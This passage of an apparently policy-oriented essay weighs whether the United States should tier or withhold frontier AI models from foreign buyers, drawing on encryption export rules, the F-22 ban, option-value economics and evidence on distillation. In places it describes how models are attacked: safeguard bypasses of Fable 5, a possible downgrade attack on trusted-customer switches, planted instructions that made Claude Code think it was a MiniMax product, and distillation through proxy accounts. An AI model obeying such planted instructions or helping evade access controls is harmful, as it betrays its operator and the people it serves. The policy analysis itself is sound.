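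The White House opposed a plan in April to extend Mythos to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. About five weeks later, after consulting the government, Anthropic announced its larger expansion. Meanwhile, the US Treasury had asked to use Mythos to check its own systems. The Next Web attributed the irritation in Europe mainly to Washington seeking the model for itself while restricting its spread to allies.

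OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has more steps. CyberScoop reported that it started in May with three levels of access to GPT-5.5. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* (McCann, 2026) describes how OpenAI reorganised it in August into a Blue tier and a more restricted Red tier. By late November, OpenAI was offering Blue for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking software patches. Red covers authorised simulated attacks and research into new vulnerabilities, and only organisations can apply for it. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval, and requests to it through OpenAI's programming interface must come from a listed internet address. OpenAI weighs applicants' identity, trustworthiness and intended use, and does not list nationality among its criteria. A government that wanted export tiers could have OpenAI add a question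 about nationality to its existing application form.

OpenAI has been moving the line between Daybreak's Blue and Red tiers as its models improve. Blue customers can use September's GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but they need Red access to do the same with November's GPT-6.2 Sol or the larger GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gives no reason, but it seems to have stopped treating the smaller model as the safer one.

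Vetting depends on the security of everyone granted access. A few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic was investigating a report that they had come in through an outside vendor. They apparently did not use the model for hacking, but a foreign intelligence service would have. OpenAI bans its Daybreak customers from reselling or passing on access, but such a ban mainly restrains customers who intend to comply.

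A short list also leaves most allied organisations without the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need them, far more than anyone can vet by hand. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, though the risk of lacking access is mostly in the future because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

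### Rationing use

A provider can sell its best model to everyone and limit how much each customer uses. Anthropic planned to do this with Fable 5 at launch because of limited capacity. Subscribers would have the model at no extra cost until 22 June and then pay for credits. A government could use the same kind of limit to let foreign users ask the strongest model occasional questions without letting them run thousands of copies of it for weeks.

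Capping each customer's usage would limit large-scale uses such as automated research and distillation, since training a rival model takes a great many answers. It would not stop the model from giving a single dangerous answer, and customers could get around it by opening more accounts or buying through intermediaries. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests, and these records could also help it find accounts that work together.

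A spending cap has the same weakness as a size limit. A fixed budget buys six to seven times as many tasks with GPT-6.2 Sol as it did with GPT-6 Astra in September, at about the same overall quality.

### Short keys for foreigners

American companies have sold deliberately weaker software abroad before. In the early 1990s the State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions. From 1992 it let companies export software fairly easily if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and 2^88 times as many 128-bit keys. The export limit for RSA, a method that browsers and servers use to agree on a secret key, was 512 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, shipped a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

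Key length was a better dividing line for encryption exports than anything available for AI, because any engineer could check it and anyone could calculate how long trying every key would take. It still went out of date within a few years. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke the encryption of a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling strong encryption of their own. In January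 2000 the Commerce Department allowed exports of retail encryption software with keys of any length to most countries, after a single review.

Many web servers went on supporting export-grade encryption after the rule ended so that old browsers could connect, and in 2015 researchers found ways to exploit it. In an attack called FREAK, someone between a browser and a server changes the browser's opening message into a request for export-grade RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug. Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer then at the University of Pennsylvania, broke such a key in under half a day for about $100 of rented computing. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the National Security Agency's website.

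In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian and colleagues reported a similar flaw, Logjam, in another method of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that number, the team could break a connection in about a minute. Weak encryption meant for foreigners was still exposing Americans fifteen years after the restriction ended.

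Hosted AI models are unlikely to linger as export-grade encryption did, which survived because no one could recall the copies on machines around the world. A provider can retire a hosted model everywhere at once, as OpenAI plans to do with API access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in February 2027. But the downgrade trick may have a counterpart. In FREAK, the attacker got a strong system to use its weak mode. With Fable and Mythos, the attacker would want to get the public version to behave like the trusted one, and every switch for trusted customers is a possible target.

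Export-grade encryption became worthless to its buyers as computers got faster, whereas export-grade AI becomes more useful to them each time a small model catches up with a large one, and the government loses the advantage it meant to keep.

### The fighter that stayed at home

Since 1997 Congress has barred the sale of the F-22 fighter to any foreign government, out of concern that its stealth technology would leak. Representative David Obey added the ban to a defence spending bill. The F-22 is built to defeat other aircraft, and it can cruise above the speed of sound without afterburners and carry more air-to-air missiles inside its body than the F-35 can. Japan wanted to buy the F-22, could not, and chose the F-35 in 2011. The United States had developed the F-35 with eight partner countries and intended it for export from the start. Manufacturers have delivered more than a thousand F-35s,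 while the US Air Force received fewer than 200 F-22s.

The United States exported the newer aircraft, which has more modern sensors and software, but Congress kept a particular kind of air combat performance at home. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Mythos arrangement, which restricts a few abilities. Barring foreigners from the entire latest model goes much further.

The United States also keeps some control over the F-35 after selling it, because operators rely on American-led support for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. In 2019 it expelled Türkiye from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system and withheld the aircraft Türkiye had ordered. An F-35 already abroad could fly for a while without American help, whereas a hosted model would stop working as soon as its provider cut off access.

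The main difference between fighter jets and AI models is how long a lead lasts. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017. An export ban can protect a twelve-year lead with little revision. OpenAI's cheaper model matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score in eleven weeks.

### The case for export-grade intelligence

The essay in the Chicago Policy Review draws on this defence precedent to argue that the United States is moving towards "export-grade intelligence", meaning hosted AI whose strength varies by country and which remains under American control. It argues that selling technology widely after the Cold War served American power by spreading American standards, making foreign economies depend on American suppliers and paying for the next generation of products. Wide sales of models below the frontier still serve American power, but selling frontier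 AI is riskier because a rival such as China can copy or distil what it buys. The essay therefore recommends that the United States sell ordinary models freely and keep the best ones under access it can revoke. Close allies would bargain for stronger models and shorter delays, while other partners would get more limited versions on shorter notice of withdrawal. The companies would stay private but work under "a Lockheed Martin security layer over Microsoft economics".

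The argument is strongest on hosting, which gives the seller far finer control than shipping a browser or an aircraft does. The essay concedes that American leverage lasts only while the best models are far enough ahead of the rest to make access valuable. The Astra example suggests the government would have to redraw the tiers every few months to keep the gap it intended.

The two precedents also fit different products. Mythos resembles the F-35, which is sold to a short list of approved buyers who accept conditions. Fable is more like Netscape's browser, a mass product for hundreds of millions of people whom no official has checked. A tier scheme that works for Mythos may not work for Fable, and most of the money is probably in Fable.

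So far the prediction has proved only partly right. The June order treated Britain and China alike, so it did not rank countries. In November Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI now sort customers by purpose and trustworthiness. Washington could fairly quickly adapt these systems to rank countries, but it has announced no plan to do so.

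## The value of keeping the choice open

Keeping the power to stop exports has drawbacks even if a government never uses it, so the government needs a reason to prefer it to deciding one way or the other. Economists worked out that reason in the 1970s while thinking about wilderness.

### Forests and factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a government could either develop or preserve, where development can't be undone and the future value of the wilderness is uncertain. The usual method was to estimate the average benefit of each choice and pick the larger. Arrow and Fisher showed that this undervalues preservation if the planner will know more later, because land preserved now can still be developed then. They called this overlooked value quasi-option value, which many economists now call option value.

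The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, part of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a simple example. A planner can clear a forest for farmland now or wait. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it later proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary, while clearing it late is worth 140 either way. A planner who waits can therefore get 320 or 140, while one who promised to preserve the forest forever would get 320 or 60.

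Businesses face the same problem. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagined a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will settle permanently at $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average after paying for the factory. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. The option to wait is therefore worth $86. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake.

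Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed the idea at length in a 1994 book. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, then showed that the forest and factory problems are mathematically the same. In both, waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something and is still free to act on it.

### Whether the idea fits AI exports

Publishing an AI model's weights is like clearing the forest, since nobody can take them back, while selling hosted access is more like leaving the forest standing for another year.

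The argument holds only if the future of AI is uncertain, which few people would dispute, and if the government learns something useful while it can still act. The OECD notes that a government gains nothing by waiting if waiting cannot reduce its ignorance. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed the information would arrive whatever the planner decided. That is mostly true of information about the speed of AI progress, since laboratories will make their discoveries whoever their customers are. But a government can learn how foreign customers react to a cut-off only by imposing one.

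The choice also has to stay usable, which requires keeping the weights secret and having an effective legal power to block exports. The United States must also be able to keep the choice open without losing much. Pindyck's theory suggests this may be difficult, because foreign customers have options too. A bank that rebuilds its software around an American model makes an investment it cannot easily undo. If Washington might cut off the model, the bank has a reason to wait or buy elsewhere. Pindyck argued that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives do.

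The forest analogy also overstates the case for waiting. Leaving a forest alone does not damage it, but a government that keeps selling a frontier model while it waits may lose part of its lead, for example to rivals who train on the model's answers. The OECD describes a similar difficulty with global warming, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. When acting and waiting both cause some permanent harm, the case for waiting depends on how much harm each causes.

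### A worked example

This illustration is the reference's own and uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. A government chooses between exporting without reservation, withholding its best models now, and selling them while keeping the option to withhold. Unreserved export scores 0, and the other two choices are scored relative to it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a fast world | 0.2 |
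| G | Gain from withholding in a fast world | 40 |
| C | Cost of withholding in a slow world | 12 |
| k | Holding cost of the option | 2 |
| s | Share of G still obtainable after waiting | 0.6 |
| m | Chance of withholding by mistake in a slow world | 0 |

Withholding now gains G if the world is fast and costs C if it is slow:

pG − (1 − p)C = 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 12 = −1.6

Keeping the option gains only part of G, costs k in either world, and costs C only if the government withholds by mistake:

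psG − k − (1 − p)mC = 0.2 × 0.6 × 40 − 2 − 0 = 2.8

Keeping the option scores higher than either alternative. A government that knew in advance how fast AI would progress, and had no holding cost, would score 8. Acting late lowers that score by 3.2 and the holding cost lowers it by another 2, leaving 2.8.

Mistakes reduce the remaining margin fairly quickly. The option does worse than unreserved export if m rises above about 0.29, s falls below 0.25, or k exceeds 4.8. Smaller unfavorable changes also add up. With s at 0.4 and m at 0.1, the option is worth 0.24, which is close to nothing.

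The chance of a fast world matters in both directions. The table keeps the other numbers as they were.

| Chance of a fast world | Withhold now | Keep the option | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9.4 | −0.8 | Unreserved export |
| 10% | −6.8 | 0.4 | Keep the option |
| 20% | −1.6 | 2.8 | Keep the option |
| 30% | 3.6 | 5.2 | Keep the option |
| 40% | 8.8 | 7.6 | Withhold now |

Keeping the option is best when the chance of a fast world is between about 8% and 36%. Above that, the losses from waiting exceed the gains, as they do for Pindyck's firm when the factory is cheap. Someone who used Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% forecast for AI overtaking top experts as that chance would withhold now across almost all of that forecast range. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations might put the chance below 8% and sell freely. The option mainly suits a government that finds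 neither view convincing enough to act on.

These limits depend on the size of the gain, G. If G were 80, withholding at once would be the better choice from about 23% upwards, because waiting loses more when the gain is larger. People who think a lead in AI could decide the balance of power therefore have little reason to wait, unless they think a late start would capture nearly all of the benefit. G depends on what exclusive use of a model is worth, C and k depend on how many customers leave, and s depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up.

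Calculating option value separately and adding it to the case for hosted sales would be a mistake. Freeman and colleagues, whom the OECD quotes, call option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures", so a government without such procedures does not get it. In the example, option value is the 2.8 by which the flexible policy beats the better of the two fixed policies.

### Recognising a fast world

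The 0.6 for s covers both noticing that the world is fast and acting before the gain is gone. For instance, the government might notice three times out of four and then secure 80% of the gain. If it still secured 80% but never raised a false alarm, it would have to notice a little under a third of the time for the option to break even.

A real warning system would sometimes be wrong. Suppose the alarm sounds in three out of four fast worlds and in one out of five slow ones. Since only a fifth of possible worlds are fast, just over half of all alarms would be false. The option would still be worth 0.88, because acting on a correct alarm gains 32 and acting on a false one loses 12. With these stakes, the government should act whenever it puts the chance of a fast world above about 27%, so it should sometimes withhold a model even when it thinks the alarm is probably false.

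Tests of what models can do are the most obvious source of warnings. The classified test of cyberattack abilities that Trump ordered in June 2026 is the closest thing to an official signal. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomed it as a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But the test covers only cyberattacks, and Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, expect other dangers, including in biology.

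A dangerous model is also weak evidence of a fast world, since models would become dangerous in a slow world too, only later. Rosen and Covino noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If so, withholding Mythos alone would have done little to protect a lead. They also cited an estimate that model performance doubles every four months. Even that pace would not show that the leading models are pulling ahead, because followers may be improving just as quickly. For export decisions, it would be more useful to measure whether the doubling time is shrinking and whether the gap between the leading models and the rest is widening.

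The speed-up of AI research is probably the best signal. A government might reasonably raise its estimate of p on evidence like METR's estimate for Anthropic, but that wouldn't settle the matter, because Tadepalli's doubt about whether such gains carry over to other fields would remain.

The companies also hold most of the evidence. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on what they happen to learn and miss what developers conceal. No law reliably forces a company to report an alarming result before release. They argue that after June, executives who found dangerous biological abilities in a new model might hesitate to tell the administration. If the government acts too readily on such reports, it may therefore receive fewer of them.

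The value of a late alarm also depends on the danger. Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks used private access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start might have been enough for defenders. Vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the government to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation now, because nobody can write good test procedures in the middle of a crisis. The cost of that preparation belongs in k and would probably be worth paying.

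### What the June order suggests about alarms

Politicians may respond more to dramatic events than to analysis. Winter-Levy predicted in a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment that a stark demonstration of a new AI capability would strengthen advocates of control. Mythos Preview was such a demonstration, and the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, described the administration as "caught flat-footed by a capability jump". Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that models should have to be proved safe before release, as drugs are. By that evening the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had walked the idea back.

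So the administration arguably missed one alarm in the spring and then raised a false one in June. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had warned of that sequence in Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. He thought the White House had underrated advanced AI before Mythos, but that overreacting had "the potential to be much more damaging". His view directly challenges the example, where a mistaken ban loses 12 and missing a fast world loses up to 40. If C, the loss from a mistaken ban, were also 40, a chance of only about 9% of withholding by mistake would wipe out the option's value.

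There is fairly good evidence that June was a false alarm, at least for the bypass that prompted the order. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the weaker models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, so foreigners could get the same help without an American supplier. The government's worry was still understandable, even though the known evidence showed only a partial bypass. By Anthropic's own account, the underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so a bypass that unlocked all of that ability would have been serious.

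The trigger was also a poor way to decide which models to withhold, because every new model would set it off. No developer can currently make a model that nobody can trick. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would, as a general standard, halt nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its reasoning seems right.

The loss from an 18-day shutdown is smaller than C, which measures the loss from a lasting ban. The government also got promises of closer cooperation from Anthropic. A worldwide ban was probably not needed to get them, since Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years. Besides, these are gains in safety from an American company, whereas G is a gain over foreign rivals.

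How often a government makes such mistakes matters more than how any one of them ends, because it holds the option for years. A 10% chance each year of a lasting mistaken ban would become a 27% chance after three years and 34% after four, which is past the point where the option is worth having. There were two interventions in June, counting the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, but that is too few to estimate a rate.

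Better criteria would help. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate how serious a bypass is. It would score how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard the technique is to find. The comparison with existing tools matters most for exports, because withholding what foreigners can already get gains nothing. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would have scored low. It is not ideal for companies to write the test for their own products, but the government has published no alternative. In October, Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not tell which models the government's review framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign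 governments.

### An option in poor hands

Economists often say that option value cannot be negative, since the holder can always decline to use the option. Fisher's proof assumes that the holder makes the best choice once the facts are known, which on average is at least as good as making one choice in advance. A holder who chooses badly can do worse. If Pindyck's firm waited a year and then built its factory only if the price had fallen, it would lose about $114 on average, when it could have made $300 by building at once.

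Several critics thought the June order showed a government of this kind. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, and raised the suspicion that officials were less worried about the model than eager to hurt a company they had been feuding with. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* described a wider suspicion that senior officials pick favourites for personal and political reasons. Nobody has proved that this was the motive, but Emil Michael's later remarks about keeping AI companies in line make the suspicion harder to dismiss.

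If the motive is political, the speed of AI progress has little to do with when the government withholds a model. Mistaken bans are then more likely in a slow world, and the government may lose credibility before a fast one arrives. In the example, this raises m and lowers s, so keeping the option can easily be worth less than selling without it.

The reply does not show that a country should give up the option, partly because the option is hard to give up. An administration can promise not to use the power, but a later one can send another letter restricting exports. Publishing a model's weights removes the option only for that model. In practice, the choice is often whether to set rules for the power.

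In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries about "capricious political appointees" controlling frontier AI and would divide that power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. In *Diffuse and Democratize*, Masoud (2026) wants guardrails that keep export controls predictable across administrations. Masoud also warns that overestimating the speed of AI can justify panic, while underestimating it leaves institutions unprepared.

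Checks like these take time, which is a drawback if AI is advancing quickly. In the example, though, they can raise the option's value despite the delay. With s at 0.6 and a 20% chance of a mistaken ban, the option is worth 0.88. If a second institution's approval cut that chance to 5% but the delay reduced s to 0.5, the option would be worth 1.52.

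## What withholding gains if AI advances fast

The gain of 40 in the worked example is invented. A real gain could be that large only if a lead of a few months in AI is very valuable, foreign access gives away a meaningful part of that lead, and the country that ends access loses less than it protects. Evidence that a lead is valuable has grown quickly since the summer of 2026, but there is much less evidence about how much of the lead foreign access gives away or how much the leader would lose from a ban.

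### How a lead could grow

In most industries, a firm has to work hard just to keep a six-month lead. AI may be different because a laboratory can use its newest model to help build the next one. If the model speeds up research, the laboratory with the best model improves fastest and its lead grows.

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues suggests how large this effect might be. From METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, they infer that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. One version of their model assumes a pace of 1.2 times that level for May 2026. Suppose a foreign laboratory had to use six-month-old tools and so progressed at 1.2 times the historical pace while the leader progressed at 1.7 times. The gap would widen each year by half of what the field used to achieve in a year, even if neither laboratory sped up further. This rough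 calculation assumes the laboratories are otherwise equal, including in chips, so it probably overstates the effect of withholding a model.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Extending self-reported gains in productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on data from or about Anthropic, so one bad figure could shift more than one forecast.

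Outsiders can check such data only in limited ways. In September, METR (2026) examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. It had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for testing, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

The forecasters' record is mixed. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their forecasts then moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August, and the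 sharp revision followed in November. A government shouldn't treat 2027 as settled, but it would be odd to ignore the direction of the last two revisions.

### A test of research judgement

The argument that the lead will grow depends on AI being good at choosing which experiments to run, because laboratories have limited computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming.

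Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks were open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested described an experiment in words. The same coding agent each time, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results, and the model chose what to try next. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the standard for comparison.

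The main measure is the chip time the experts needed to reach a given result, divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it got as far as the best expert in less than half the chip time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

The rate of change matters more for exports. The leading models' score doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. A laboratory whose models were six months newer than a rival's would have got about a third more out of the same chips at the earlier rate, and would get four times as much as the rival at the recent rate. A six-month export delay would deny a foreign laboratory far more now than in 2024, if the results carry over to real research.

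These results may not carry over fully to real research. The quality of the models' final results, as opposed to the chip time they needed, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no recent acceleration. The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried did roughly half as well, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal also does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth working on.

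Jaffe and Sherburn also found nothing new from the models. None of 540 submissions had a structural component that was new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions had none either. In a separate test of judgement, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Fable 5 pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. It agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

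Jaffe and Sherburn also put their doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model. The chance that better research judgement alone would set off self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Still, the evidence suggests that AI is speeding up the search for familiar kinds of improvement, which may be enough for a lead to grow for a year or two.

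### From never to always in ten weeks

A short lead could also be valuable if a new model can do something the previous one could not do at all. The clearest case so far is hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

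GPT-6 Astra came out ten weeks after OpenAI's first customers got GPT-5.6, so a buyer kept ten weeks behind would have had GPT-5.6, which never succeeded on this network, instead of GPT-6 Astra, which always did. The quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions made the task easier for the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. The public version has those safeguards on, and a real network might have people defending it.

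The jump in underlying skill was probably smaller than the change from never to always suggests. If an attack takes twenty steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in a hundred attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 82 times. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular, shows a more gradual improvement. On its tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither solved any in the top category. But an attacker needs to complete the break-in, and a modest gain in reliability can determine whether that happens.

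Hacking also shows how hard it is to keep the benefits of a lead at home. Early access to Mythos Preview let the developers of the Firefox browser fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, and Firefox users abroad got those fixes too.

### The case an AI company makes

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a large national lead. It was published on 14 May, four weeks before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of China's best, and that the United States and its allies could extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. China would then get the equivalent of a 2028 American model only in 2029 or 2030.

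Anthropic gives several reasons why such a lead would matter. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, and models that do research speed up this cycle. AI could shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in one field would spread to others. Anthropic also expects that a government could start using a new ability in targeting or finding software flaws within weeks. It mentions that China's military already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles, but this shows interest more than speed of adoption. Armed forces usually need time to test new equipment and train people to use it, which would reduce the value of a short lead.

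Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, since the measures it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. Its evidence also concerns chips more than access to models. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its chip controls. The paper recommends blocking Chinese laboratories' access to American models, but it also urges the administration to promote American AI abroad, which is an argument against withholding models from nearly everyone else.

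### What foreign users can carry off

Foreigners can benefit from an American model by using it, by distilling it or by stealing it.

If AI advances fast, direct use matters most when the user is another AI laboratory. A firm that buys Opus 5.5 to plan its experiments gets the research judgement that TasteVal measured, at a small fraction of an expert's cost. The Chinese company MiniMax has already used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and improve its own software, and planted instructions meant to convince the tool that it was a MiniMax product. Selling the same model to a bank or a hospital gives away much less, because their work does not feed into a competing model.

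The MiniMax case comes from a September advisory by three US security agencies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

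Distillation can start with a few thousand answers from a stronger model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers and produced 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from Alibaba. Once they had the answers, they no longer needed access to o1. Another Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers in China using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the same way.

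Informed people disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have reasons to slant their answers, and neither offered a way to measure distillation's contribution. Some details in the advisory are also doubtful. Its list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have had later updates of DeepSeek's models in mind.

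A ban's effect depends largely on which side is right. If distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, cutting off the newest models should set Chinese laboratories back noticeably. If it is one factor among five, they would keep most of their speed. Either way, distillation cannot transfer all of a leading model's ability or remove the need for advanced computing power, so a distilled model tends to trail the one it learned from. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

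### Which of these a ban would stop

A ban on foreign customers works best against those who comply. It would stop a French laboratory from using the newest Claude for research and openly foreign companies from reselling access. But American companies already restrict access from China, and the firms in the advisory still got in. They used a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", services that combine access to many models and hide users' identities, and premium subscriptions shared among many developers. In April a White House memo, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

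To catch proxies that look like domestic customers, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for suspicious patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected. Providers can do both without a ban on foreigners. A ban would help mainly by closing openly foreign intermediaries and by making evasion a crime under export law as well as a breach of contract.

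Fable 5 shows how little time distillers may need. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model. The German broadcaster DW reported in July that Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 and that it rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks. By then Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than a month, including the three days before the June order. The 18-day shutdown stopped distillation, but it only delayed Moonshot. A shutdown would have to last much longer to protect a lead, and distillers could still use older models. One of the models on Moonshot's list, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, is open-weight, so no ban could have kept Moonshot from using it.

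Stopping foreign sales does not directly prevent theft. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Losing the recipe, meaning the methods and data used to build the model, may be worse than losing the weights, because a thief with enough chips could also use it to build later models. Theft combined with a ban would be particularly bad, since China would have the model and Britain would not. A government that expects fast progress should probably work on securing the laboratories before it works on export bans.

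### What the leader gives up

Even if a ban protects part of the lead, it also has drawbacks for the leader, some of which are greater when AI advances fast.

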